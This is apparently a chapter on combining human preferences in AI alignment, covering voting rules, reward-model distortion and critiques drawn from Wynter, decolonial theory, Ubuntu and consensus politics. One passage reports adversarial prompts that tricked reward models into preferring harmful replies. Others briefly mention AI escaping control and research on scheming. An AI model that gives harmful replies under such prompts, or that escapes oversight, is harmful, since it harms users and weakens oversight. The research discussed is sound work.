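A beats both B and D by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to its bad copy, D. If annotators compare each pair equally often and the model can give each reply any score, training will score B about 0.3 above A. Without D, A was 0.41 ahead, so adding D reverses their order even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

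In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) see some merit in Borda count. It tends to pick widely acceptable options over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, though critics reply that this rewards blandness. They regard near-copies as a serious problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but somebody must then decide what counts as a close resemblance. "Stay, because she needs you" and "Stay, because you would regret leaving" give the same advice for different reasons, and an engineer could treat them as one answer or two.

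A small change in how developers prepare the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, so that 60–40 and 100–0 splits both count as one win. That produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many other options they beat. A comes first because it beats B and D.

Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If 21 of A's 60 supporters pretend to prefer the clumsy D to B, B's count falls to 59.5 per cent and A wins. A contractor paid by the hour to rate replies has little reason to do this, but members of an organised campaign might.

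Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the neglect of strong preferences with an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to mention it less. This saves most users a small annoyance but may cost poorer students the money they need for college. As in the 60–40 example, many weak preferences outweigh a few strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard training does recover it in some cases, such as when the hidden differences affect every option in the same random way.

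### How much comparisons can miss

Comparisons carry some information about the strength of preferences if people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. Suppose the 100 people follow the choice formula with β = 1. Each of the 60 picks A about 73 per cent of the time, and each of the 40 picks B about 95 per cent of the time. A then wins only 46 per cent of the comparisons, so training favours B, as the sum did. The builder learns more about how much people care when their choices are less consistent.

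Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility a developer may lose by using comparisons. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and divided the highest achievable average by the average that a training method achieves. The worst value of this ratio over all possible populations is the method's *distortion*. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

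(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 10, this is about 5, so whatever method the developer uses, some population will get at most about a fifth of the average utility it could have had. RLHF and DPO can do worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, their distortion is at least about β when β is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how the developer selects pairs for comparison.

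*Nash learning from human feedback* has the best guarantee, about β/2. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average in a vote, rather than scoring each reply. In the cycle above, it would give A, B and C each a third of the time. In the example with the clumsy copy, it would always give A, because A beats both of the others.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. The calculation also gives everyone the same β and the same range of utilities. It therefore compares how much people care by assuming that hesitation means the same thing for everyone, so a naturally indecisive person will look as though they care little.

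In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model trained in the standard way can score one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This cannot happen if each reply has its own independent score. But a real reward model calculates all its scores from shared features, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the most frequent or most pronounced differences have the most influence on the fitted model. If annotators mostly disagree about length, for example, the model may get length right on average but reverse a preference about tact that everyone shares. Ge and colleagues' proof covers simple models that add up fixed features, though later work extends it to richer ones. They also designed a rule, based on Copeland's, that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. In autumn 2026, *Axiom Satisfiability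 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examined how to impose such requirements on reward models and what trade-offs this involves.

### Technical repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a single score from hiding disagreement. The table applies some of them to the 60 and the 40, assuming that everyone chooses firmly, that each person's less preferred reply is worth 0, and that training fully achieves its aim.

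| Method | Reply if the 40 gain 3 units each from B | Reply if the 40 gain 1 unit each from B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of utilities | B | A |
| Train one reward model on comparisons | A | A |
| Nash learning | A | A |
| Maximise the worst-off group's score | A 75% of the time, B 25% | A 50% of the time, B 50% |
| Train a separate model for each person | Each user's favourite | Each user's favourite |

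In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to help the worst-off group. They proved that a single reward model must poorly fit a small group with distinctive preferences. They also showed this in an experiment with film reviews, where a majority wanted positive texts and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on one combined reward wrote positive texts and ignored length. Their alternative groups annotators by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the assistant to raise the lowest group score. It outperformed existing methods in their tests.

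This prevents a majority from ignoring everyone else, but it still depends on the scale. Strangely, when the 40 in the example care three times as much about B, they get it half as often, because each B benefits them more, so fewer are needed to bring them level with the 60. Group size makes no difference, so a group of one would count as much as a group of 99. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve this protection, and whether it extends to a group that wants to harm others.

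Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is to learn a distribution of utilities for each reply instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign to the builder that people may disagree about the reply. They tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some annotators looked for helpful replies and others for harmless ones. They also used prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25 per cent of these prompts. One version of the new method did so for 32 per cent when it used only the average of each distribution, but for 13 per cent when the researchers marked down replies with a wide spread. This version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, slightly below the standard model's 68 per cent.

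The method is good at revealing disagreement that a single score hides, but it doesn't determine how to handle that disagreement. Marking down contested replies makes sense when people disagree about whether to help someone build a weapon. In the grandmother case, it would count against both A and B, and the winner might be a list of local care services that nobody objects to but that doesn't answer the question.

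With separate models, each user can have the reply they would want, whether that is A or B. This solves the problem completely when a reply affects nobody else and the builder knows the user well. At present, the builder often doesn't know the user well enough, since Eldagla and colleagues found that adding a personal part to a reward model barely changed its accuracy. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised assistants may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A reply can also affect other people, such as the grandmother, who will live with the result whichever model gives the advice. If the mother has a personal assistant too, it may be helping her write a message begging her child to stay. The family would then still disagree, even though each assistant was well aligned with its user. Russell's plan for billions of models faces the same difficulty,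 which is why he needs the sum.

### Trade-offs that somebody has to make

Russell's reply that every decision-maker faces trade-offs is largely correct. A health minister who funds home care has less money for schools, and refusing to compare the two just leaves last year's budget in place. An assistant can ask the user a question first, but it must eventually say something. Critics of adding up preferences therefore cannot object merely that it requires trade-offs.

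People can object to the choices a builder makes when combining their preferences. A parliament also acts for many people, without having to put every value on one scale. It can declare some things not for sale and leave many decisions to families, who can keep talking until everyone can accept a plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate the standards each AI system should meet, instead of making one system maximise everyone's combined preferences. Even Russell does not leave everything to the sum of preferences, because he thinks the right to life prevails over a religious belief that requires killing.

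Parliaments also make their trade-offs in public. Voters can read the budget, complain about it and elect somebody else. A developer who trains one reward model also decides between the 60 and the 40, but may do so without realizing it, by leaving a clumsy copy of B in the data.

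## Does combining preferences assume a single human standpoint?

Russell thinks that adding up everybody's utilities leaves each person's values as they are. Critics reply that a builder who combines preferences has already settled on one idea of what a human being is. This objection usually runs four claims together:

1. The people whom the builder asks come from one group.
2. The designers' own view decides the result, whoever answers the questions.
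3. The system ends up with one ranking for everybody.
4. Every input has to take the form of a separate individual's ranking.

Better sampling can fix the first problem. If OpenAI's forty contractors were too young and too alike, a developer can recruit older people, people without internet access and people in more countries. This costs money, but it is possible in principle.

Sampling does much less to limit the designers' influence. *Identifying Potential Inlets of Man in the Artificial Intelligence Development Process* (Workman and Dancy, 2023) gives the example of a developer who compares two models by overall accuracy. Suppose one group makes up 90 per cent of the data and another makes up 10 per cent. The first model is right about everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. The second is right about 90 per cent of the larger group and half of the smaller one. The first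 model's overall accuracy is 90 per cent and the second's is 86, so the developer picks the model that fails the entire smaller group. That group was in the data, but the developer chose a measure that hid the model's errors on it. Reporting accuracy for each group would fix this case, and giving outsiders a say over the measures would help with others.

A wider sample of people can make the single ranking worse, because each score then combines more disagreement. Separate models for different users would help, as would learning a range of utilities for each reply.

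None of these remedies affects the claim about inputs. Even if a developer surveyed the whole world, put the design to a vote and gave every user a personal model, each input would still be one person's ranking of finished options. Critics need a philosophical argument to show that this is a problem.

### One kind of human taken for all

Several critics of AI draw on the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), she argues that every society has a "descriptive statement" of the human, an account of what it is to be a good man or woman of one's kind. People experience this account as a fact of nature because they attach it to something beyond human control. Medieval Christians, for instance, believed that humans were sinful by nature and saw the earth's motionless, lowly position as confirmation.

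Renaissance thinkers replaced the Christian sinner with a rational, political subject, whom Wynter calls Man1. In the nineteenth century, liberal thinkers redescribed this subject as an economic being, and Darwin as a biological one. The ideal form of this new subject, Man2, is a breadwinner or investor who masters scarcity. Christians treated heretics and infidels as outsiders. Under Man1, the outsiders were the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans, whom Europeans classed as irrational. Under Man2, they are the jobless poor and people whom racial theories ranked as less evolved.

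Wynter calls each of these models a "genre" of the human. She objects that one genre, Western bourgeois Man, "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". She thinks every earlier society also mistook its own account of the human for nature, but Europeans spread theirs across the world through conquest and slavery. She also credits the same upheaval with making the natural sciences possible.

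Wynter's economic Man resembles the chooser of utility theory, who ranks options and trades one scarce good for another, though she was not writing about voting rules or AI. The resemblance does not show that the theory is wrong about anyone, since its axioms could have come from a bourgeois culture and still describe how a Tanzanian farmer chooses seed. Adding up preferences with equal weights also includes everyone, whereas in Wynter's account the idea of Man depends on treating some people as inferior. Her followers can answer that a method may count everyone and still treat them all as one genre of human. This is again the claim about inputs, which the history of the idea cannot prove.

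Dancy and Saucier (2021), in *AI and Blackness*, looked for this default human in ConceptNet, a network of common-sense knowledge that AI systems can use. Its makers had already applied a procedure to reduce racial and gender bias. Dancy and Saucier measured how closely racial terms were related in the network to words for the human and the less than human, and found that "black man" was closer to the less-than-human words. They concluded that work on bias and representation does not go deep enough. However, ConceptNet had only six links for "black man" and none for "black woman", compared with more than 1,000 for "man", so some of the scores were little better than guesses. More data might have changed them, in which case the problem would be partly one of sampling.

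### Whose knowledge counts as universal

*Coloniality*, a term from the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, means the patterns of power and knowledge that persist after colonial rule formally ends. Zhang and Lu's *Beyond Preference Aggregation* describes three parts of the idea: a racial hierarchy with Europe as the norm, a division of labour that leaves former colonies with the low-value work, and the coloniality of knowledge, which is the habit of treating European knowledge as universal and everyone else's as local.

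*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) extends it to the training of language models. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that a company acts like a colonial power if it regards its own moral philosophy as universally correct and leaves no room for another. He gives three reasons to think AI companies do this.

Customers of a closed model can adjust it only as far as its owner allows. By contrast, Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, could train Meta's openly available Llama 2 further on Kiswahili text and local questions about health and farming. Companies also start from Western theories of duty, consequences or virtue, all of which look for what is right everywhere. Anthropic, for example, told an AI rater to choose the "more ethical and moral" reply, as though that meant the same thing to everybody. Finally, alignment begins with explicit instructions, although many societies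 have passed on their morality through stories, masks and dance.

The first two reasons concern who decides. A community with an open model could hire its own annotators and write its own rules, which would address much of Varshney's complaint. But if it trained a reward model in the usual way, it would still combine separate rankings, as OpenAI does.

Comparing replies is one of the few steps in alignment that does not require anyone to state a rule. An annotator who grew up with the Mahabharata can recognise the better reply without being able to say why, and the participants in the PRISM study had no guidelines to follow. But the system learns only which reply the annotator chose, not the story that informed her choice. It does not learn which father and son in the epic she was thinking of, or whether their situation resembles the next user's.

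Zhang and Lu object that aggregation assumes that values are commensurable and that people are "symmetrically situated". One of their examples is the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, in which automated risk assessment disproportionately targeted immigrant families. That was a serious injustice, but nobody had collected those families' preferences and added them up, so it is weak evidence against aggregation. Their more relevant point is that inequality shapes what people want before anybody asks them. Like Elster's fox, someone who has learned to expect little may ask for little. This is a good reason not to take every preference at face value, but it applies just as much to what people say in a village meeting, so the problem isn't specific to rankings.

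The philosopher Yuk Hui more radically doubts that technology is the same thing everywhere. His term *cosmotechnics*, as Perera and Koh (2024) quote it, means "the unification of the cosmic and moral order through technical activities". On this view, every technology belongs to some picture of the world and of people's place in it. Hui told Gardels in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots* that China's modernisers had spent 150 years embracing the Western picture, in which technology is a set of tools for human dominion over everything else. So an AI assistant built by Chinese engineers is not necessarily an example of Chinese cosmotechnics.

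In an exchange that the P2P Foundation reproduces, Gardels suggested to Hui that Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to consist mainly of gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that cosmotechnics was never only about conquering nature, and that people who forget this let one form of life dominate through technology.

Hui's position suggests that a builder should ask whether a machine ought to maximise anything before asking whose preferences it should maximise. But he has not worked this out for AI. In *Zenbat buru hainbat teknologia*, an interview in the Basque magazine Argia, he asked how to promote a diversity of artificial intelligences and said there was none at present. *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026), ICI Berlin's announcement of a symposium on his work, points out that his latest book is about AI but that the book doesn't mention cosmotechnics. He gives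 builders a reason to look for alternatives, but no argument that rankings cannot express what other traditions value.

### What safety researchers write about

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, drew testable predictions from Wynter's idea. If AI safety researchers treat one kind of human as representative of all humans, we would expect them to seldom treat harm to Black people as a safety problem. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

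Two versions of a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, coded the papers. The first sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. It kept 8,374 papers on safety or ethics. The second read those abstracts again, discarded papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue, and recorded the methods, any harm to people and any mention of race. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

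| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 papers |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, 6 of them in passing. Safety's share of all accepted papers grew from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics.

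Silva and Oduro checked the coding with a second language model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed closely on whether a paper named Black communities (Cohen's kappa of 0.91) but only moderately on which papers to discard (0.46). One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96.

The coding rules explain part of the result. They put research on social bias in language models in the ethics class unless the researchers studied it mainly as a safety problem, so the safety class was always going to contain few papers about race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and also report a figure that does not depend on the classes. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms. Some safety papers may also discuss race in the full text but not in the abstract.

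The study is fairly good evidence of what safety researchers choose to study and put in their abstracts, which supports the claim that designers' views matter. It does not test the logic of aggregation. More than half of the safety papers were about interpreting models' inner workings or attacking models to find weaknesses, and most such work doesn't involve combining preferences. Researchers could mention race in every abstract and still add up separate rankings, or ignore race completely and use a sound method of aggregation.

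### The argument about inputs

The claim that survives better sampling, wider consultation and personal models can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. To combine preferences, a builder needs a ranking from each person, which that person holds separately from everyone else.
2. Some people's values do not fit into such a ranking without losing something that ought to affect what the system does.
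3. A builder whose system acts only on such rankings treats those people as separate choosers, which they are not.
4. Combining preferences therefore favours one conception of the person over others.

The first premise describes current practice well. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as a pipeline from people's judgments to a learned objective to the system's behaviour. Harsanyi and Arrow also start with one set of preferences for each individual, but their theorems do not require the individual to be a single human being. A family could agree on one ranking through discussion, and the theorems would apply to families as they do to people, as long as each family's ranking met the conditions. Somebody would have to decide where one family ends and another begins, which is awkward for a married woman with duties to two households. So the premise should be that a builder needs separate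 units, each with its own ranking. Developers have chosen individuals as the units, but they could choose others.

Critics can draw on anthropology for the second premise. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) writes that AI developers tend to picture the self as bounded and autonomous, and a community as a collection of such selves. In most human societies, she argues, people have thought of persons as relational, meaning that someone becomes a person by giving, receiving and being recognised by others. This view does not deny that individuals have their own traits or autonomy. Schmer-Galunder also admits that anthropologists did much of their early work for colonial administrations and made many of the mistakes she now finds in AI.

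One of her examples is the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described. Men stake much of a year's income at even odds on a bird that is plainly going to lose. An observer using the usual choice formula would conclude that they were careless or loved risk. Geertz thought they were showing loyalty to their allies and saving face. Another example comes from Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. In many societies, a person who receives a gift must give something in return, but only after some time, and repaying it at once turns the gift into a purchase.

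The grandmother may have raised the user, in which case caring for her now would return a gift from twenty years ago. A defender of preferences can express this in a ranking by describing the options more finely, so that staying out of gratitude and staying to clear a debt count as two different outcomes, and the user can rank one above the other. This always works in theory, but no annotator sees options in that form, and if every motive creates a new option, the builder learns very little from one case about the next.

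Schmer-Galunder's examples are also stronger evidence against using numbers than against using rankings. A Balinese man can rank backing his cousin's bird above winning money without putting loyalty and money on a common scale. Cases of people who cannot rank the options at all, or whose ranking depends on a conversation that has not happened yet, are clearer evidence for the premise. The premise is therefore true of the comparisons that developers now collect, but nobody in this debate has shown that it is true of every possible ranking.

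The third premise is too quick to infer what a builder assumes from what the builder records. An official can use a form with space for one address without believing that nobody lives in two places. Still, simplifying can do harm if it always distorts in the same direction. That may happen here, because the process keeps wishes that one person can state alone and loses arrangements that three people have to work out together.

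A builder could test how much the premise matters by asking fifty families to discuss the grandmother's case. Each member would first rank some replies alone, and then the family would rank them together. The builder would train one reward model on the separate rankings and another on the joint ones, then compare the advice each produces. If the advice is much the same, the premise makes little practical difference for this sort of question. Existing results are not enough to tell. For instance, the high autonomy scores of leading assistants in Jeripity Venkata's study could come from the text they learned from, the instructions to annotators or the annotators themselves.

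Combining preferences favours values that people can report one at a time, as rankings of finished options. Critics usually draw a stronger conclusion, but the method does not commit anyone to Western values, because a person can rank family duty first every time. Builders who rely on it should check how much it leaves out for people who don't hold their values in this form.

### Preferences about other people

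The most natural reply to the critics is that preferences can be about anything. A person may want to honour her ancestors, keep the family together or leave a river undisturbed. The axioms of utility restrict how preferences relate to one another but not their content. This fully answers anyone who thinks preferences are selfish by definition.

Critics answer that owing something is different from wanting it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) states that "relational obligations are not preferences" and gives the example of an AI companion whose memory and emotional mirroring make a user attached to it over weeks or months. Each message may look harmless, so comparing pairs of messages won't reveal the problem. This is a weakness of current training, but a developer could ask people to compare whole months of conversation. The example therefore doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that preferences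 cannot represent relationships at all.

Promises make the difference clearer. If the user has promised to look after the grandmother, she can release the user from the promise, but the user cannot do this alone, however much they come to want the job. A defender can include this in the user's preferences, as a wish to keep the promise unless she releases them from it. That represents the obligation accurately, but a system that acts on it has to find out what the grandmother has said as well as what the user wants.

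A builder who adds these preferences up faces a further difficulty. Suppose two grandmothers need the last place in a care home. The first would gain 10 units of utility from it, and each of her eight relatives would gain 2 units from knowing she was safe. The second would gain 20 units but has no family. The total is 26 for the first and 20 for the second, so the first gets the place because she has relatives who love her, even though the second needs it more.

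The builder could avoid this by leaving out preferences about other people. But then the sum would leave out the relatives' concern for their grandmother, and the reply that preferences can include relationships would no longer help. A builder who keeps those preferences needs another rule to protect people who are alone. The reply shows that a person's preferences can include relationships, but not that adding up preferences treats people fairly.

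### Agreeing on what would be a catastrophe

Another reply is that the main purpose of AI safety is to prevent disasters, and people don't need a shared ethics for that. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, similarly said that the possibility that digital intelligence might replace humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

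Some work on AI does not require people to share a standpoint. A Confucian, a Catholic and an atheist may all want a working off switch, for different reasons. An engineer who is trying to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen does not first have to settle what a person is.

Silva and Oduro object that people have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Most leading AI companies have published frameworks that require extra safeguards when a model becomes capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or of escaping human control. Few include a threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread. Among the exceptions, NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Efforts to prevent harm can also harm people. Silva and Oduro point to research showing that filters for toxic language, and some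 alignment training, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. People who agree on which disasters to prevent may therefore still disagree about who should bear the burden of prevention.

The reply also covers less of the field than its supporters suggest. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Another 398 were about alignment training, which usually requires someone to define good behaviour. Even an assistant that will never threaten humanity has to decide what to tell the user about the grandmother.

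### Who speaks for a tradition

Defenders of preferences can also accuse the critics of false universality, since critics often write as if a whole culture held one view. Gardels admitted that his contrast between China and the West risked "reductive essentialism". He also quoted Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who thinks French and American values differ in important ways. Individual countries are divided too. In the World Values Survey, Germans disagreed about whether adult children owe their parents care, so an AI builder who assumed a single German view would be wrong about many Germans.

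Some critics make this charge themselves. Zhang and Lu complain that researchers treat "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as stable units, reducing groups whose members disagree to a fixed profile. They note that a well-paid technology worker and a badly paid content moderator in the same country may have very different experiences of AI. They would give people more say based on their position, for example if they moderate disturbing content or if automated systems often misclassify them.

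Wynter isn't asking for a separate model for each culture either. Following the scholar Katherine McKittrick, Diversity Reading List's *The Re-Enchantment of Humanism* describes Wynter's project as a "counterhumanism" that breaks with sorting people into static categories. According to Los Angeles Review of Books' *Technology After Hegemony*, Hui opposes replacing Western universalism with a Chinese version. The charge of treating cultures as fixed therefore fails against these three, though it holds against anyone who infers "this user should get reply B" from "this user is Chinese". The argument about inputs requires only that some people, anywhere, have values that do not fit a separate ranking, so it doesn't depend on that inference.

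Zhang and Lu's alternative also leaves open what a builder should do when people who share a position disagree. Two content moderators in Nairobi, for example, may face the same risks at work and still want opposite advice about a grandmother. Their shared position gives them a claim to be heard, but it doesn't settle their disagreement. Zhang and Lu fairly describe their approach as more a critical lens than a design blueprint.

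The strongest reply to critics is that asking for a community's view can hide dissent. A developer who asks people individually can hear from a daughter who would never contradict her father in front of others, while one who asks for the community's view will usually hear only from the father. Varshney quotes a scholar, Igboin, who regrets that colonial rule disrupted Africa's "traditional machinery of moral homogeneity", but some of the people who lived under it may have welcomed the disruption.

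Varshney takes this problem seriously in his own tradition. He reports the objection that an idealised picture of Hinduism as tolerant hides the oppression of Dalits, who fall below the traditional caste hierarchy, and Adivasis, or tribal peoples. He also acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify vigilantism and laws against Muslims. He answers that Hinduism has always contained argument, including critical readings of scripture by the Dalit rights champion B. R. Ambedkar, and cites the view that caste can be separated from the rest of the tradition. This is a reasonable defence of Hindu thought as a source of ideas, but an AI developer working in an Indian village still has to decide whether to interview the priest, the Dalit labourer or both. The obvious safeguard is to ask each person separately.

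Adding up the answers gives the labourer no such protection. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a majority's preferences may conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities. It treats preferences as evidence about how a system should behave, not as the final standard. If 99 annotators choose one reply and a lone dissenter chooses the other, a reward model fitted to that pair will score the majority's reply about 4.6 higher, and the assistant will hardly ever give hers. Being asked in private helps her, and so does having some decisions that are hers to make whatever the others want. A builder can provide both without combining everyone's preferences into one ranking.

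Relational thinkers rightly point out a drawback of private interviews. The daughter might change her mind after listening to her grandmother, and her later answer might be wiser. But she might also change it because her father was in the room. A builder could talk to her alone first, then to the whole family, and keep both answers.

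## Setting the target from relational ideas of the person: Ubuntu and Confucian ethics

A builder who interviews the daughter alone and then with her family still has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Ethical traditions that start from relationships offer some help. Two that come up often in writing about AI are Ubuntu, from southern Africa, and Confucian ethics, from East Asia. Philosophers call both "relational", but Gädeke points out that the label also covers feminist and possibly Marxist and Christian approaches, and asks what they share. A builder needs more than the label, because Ubuntu and Confucian ethics differ about what a grandchild owes and why.

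### Becoming a person through others

Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa. People usually explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The saying is about character more than biology. It means that human beings become persons in the full sense through how they live with others.

Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* uses this idea to argue that the harms of AI, especially of automated decisions, violate people's relational personhood. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) sets out the steps of the argument. Western philosophers made rationality the mark of a person, and someone can be rational alone. Under Ubuntu, people maintain their personhood by serving their community. They can lose it by damaging social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and they can regain it, though they always remain biologically human.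 On this account, predictive policing is wrong because it reduces someone to data points and separates them from their community, which weakens both the person and the community.

That describes well what surveillance can do to people, but it doesn't mean a builder should simply measure relationships instead of rationality. Software that scored loan applicants by their friends' debts would use their relationships and might treat them worse. The idea that people can lose their personhood also raises the question of who decides when someone has lost it.

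African philosophers have disagreed for decades about how far the community makes someone a person. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti wrote in 1984 that, in traditional African thought, people earn personhood over a lifetime by taking on duties in their community, and some fail to earn it. In his account, an elder is more fully a person than an infant, and duties come before rights. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this gave the community too large a role. He argued that a community shapes its members, but that people also have reason, a moral sense and a capacity to choose, none of which depends on anyone's approval. In his view, people can therefore criticise their community and have rights against it.

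Menkiti's defenders reply that he was describing moral excellence, and that nobody has to earn the right not to be harmed. Gyekye's critics think the two men's views were closer than they seemed, because Gyekye let the common good override rights in some cases.

The dispute matters when a user turns down their family's plan. A builder who follows Menkiti might have the assistant treat the family's disapproval as a sign that the user is falling short as a person. One who follows Gyekye would have it treat the disapproval as an opinion that the user can answer. Gyekye's view is the safer starting point for a product that strangers use, because the assistant hears only one side of a family quarrel and cannot judge how fully someone has achieved personhood.

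### Metz's principle

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, has tried to turn Ubuntu into a principle that distinguishes right acts from wrong ones. The principle concerns relationships that combine *identity* and *solidarity*. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and freely take part in common projects. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Colleagues who work well together but don't care what happens to each other share only an identity, while an anonymous donor shows only solidarity. In Metz's view, an act is right if it honours people's capacity for relationships that combine both, and wrong if it disrespects that capacity, for instance by dominating someone or setting people against each other.

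Honouring such relationships is different from maximising them. A system that tried to produce as many harmonious families as possible might break up one family to reconcile two others. Metz's principle forbids this, so a builder cannot apply it by simply replacing happiness with harmony as the quantity to maximise. According to a summary of one of his talks in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Ubuntu often supports the same moral intuitions as Western theories, but for different reasons.

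Metz applied African ideas to AI in *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). His target is a machine that adds up everybody's well-being, including their satisfied preferences, and does whatever produces the largest total. He has four objections:

- **It ignores dignity.** A self-driving car carries two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. The sum favours the passengers. Metz thinks the pedestrian's dignity forbids it, whether that dignity comes from a life force given by God or from belonging to a network of relationships, the two sources that African thinkers usually name.
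- **It ignores the rights of groups.** If a large population enslaved a small people to mine its minerals, the benefits might outweigh the suffering. An automated weapon that maximised the total would then help the enslavers put down a revolt.
- **It ignores family.** A household robot that can save only one person should, at least by default, save its owner's mother before a visitor. A robot that maximised the total would prefer the visitor if the mother was old and sick.
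- **It forbids some generosity.** A hungry mother may give her food to her son even if she would benefit from it more. A strict maximiser would have to tell her to eat it herself.

Metz accepts that followers of Immanuel Kant also believe in dignity and allow self-sacrifice, so the objections about groups and families are more distinctively African. A defender of preferences could give the robot a rule about mothers if its owner wanted one. But Metz regards helping one's family as a duty, which would still hold if the owner forgot to mention it or no longer felt like helping.

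"Family first" needs limits, which depend largely on whom the machine serves. Adding up preferences failed the grandmother who had no relatives to want the last care-home place for her, and she would do no better if every household's assistant favoured its own grandmother. But Metz also calls it "patently unjust" for officials to spend public resources on their own families. A builder could therefore let a family's assistant favour that family, while requiring the care home's system to allocate places by need.

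Metz's version leaves out much of the religious background. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz refuses to base morality on metaphysics but then bases it on metaphysics anyway, by deriving people's moral status from properties that give them value. This raises the suspicion that he has rejected only African metaphysics. His thinner version has the practical advantage that a user can accept it without believing in a life force, but a builder who adopts it should not tell a believer that this is all Ubuntu means.

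### Talking until everyone can accept a plan

Metz's principle does not explain how people should decide when they disagree. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu found an answer in the councils of the Ashanti, whose empire covered much of what is now Ghana. In *Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics*, Wiredu admits that generalisations about traditional Africa should be treated with caution, but thinks there is plenty of evidence that councils sought consensus as a matter of principle, deliberately trying to go beyond majority rule. According to The Republic's *Wiredu's Consensus*, a vote in such a system only confirms what the whole community has already agreed.

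Wiredu objects to majority rule because the same people can keep losing. In *Democracy by Consensus*, he recalls that the Athenian assembly found Socrates guilty by about 280 votes to 220. If opinion always divided the same way, the 220 could attend every meeting and never affect a decision. The 40 annotators who prefer reply B are in a similar position when a developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices.

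Consensus in Wiredu's sense requires people to agree on what to do, but they can still disagree about what is true or right. The family might agree that the user will go abroad for a year while an aunt moves in, even though the mother still believes that grandchildren should stay.

A builder could use the same method to write rules for an assistant. The builder would ask ten people what they could not accept in either of two replies, rather than which one they preferred, then have them rewrite the reply together. They would repeat this until nobody objected to using the result, and the builder would record any remaining disagreements. This takes far longer than collecting clicks. Mhlambi, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), said that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" and that this is fine. The delay is acceptable for a rule that will govern millions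 of conversations, but nobody could produce a dataset as large as Community Alignment this way, so consensus is better suited to writing an assistant's principles than to rating its replies.

Critics have raised several problems with consensus politics, and most apply to the builder's meeting as well. Wiredu illustrated his view with an Akan image of a crocodile with two heads and one stomach. The heads fight over food that will feed them both. The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze replied that people's real interests may conflict. Two sisters have such a conflict if both want to leave and one has to stay. Consensus also favours whoever can hold out longest, so an elder with a free afternoon may outlast a granddaughter who has to get to work.

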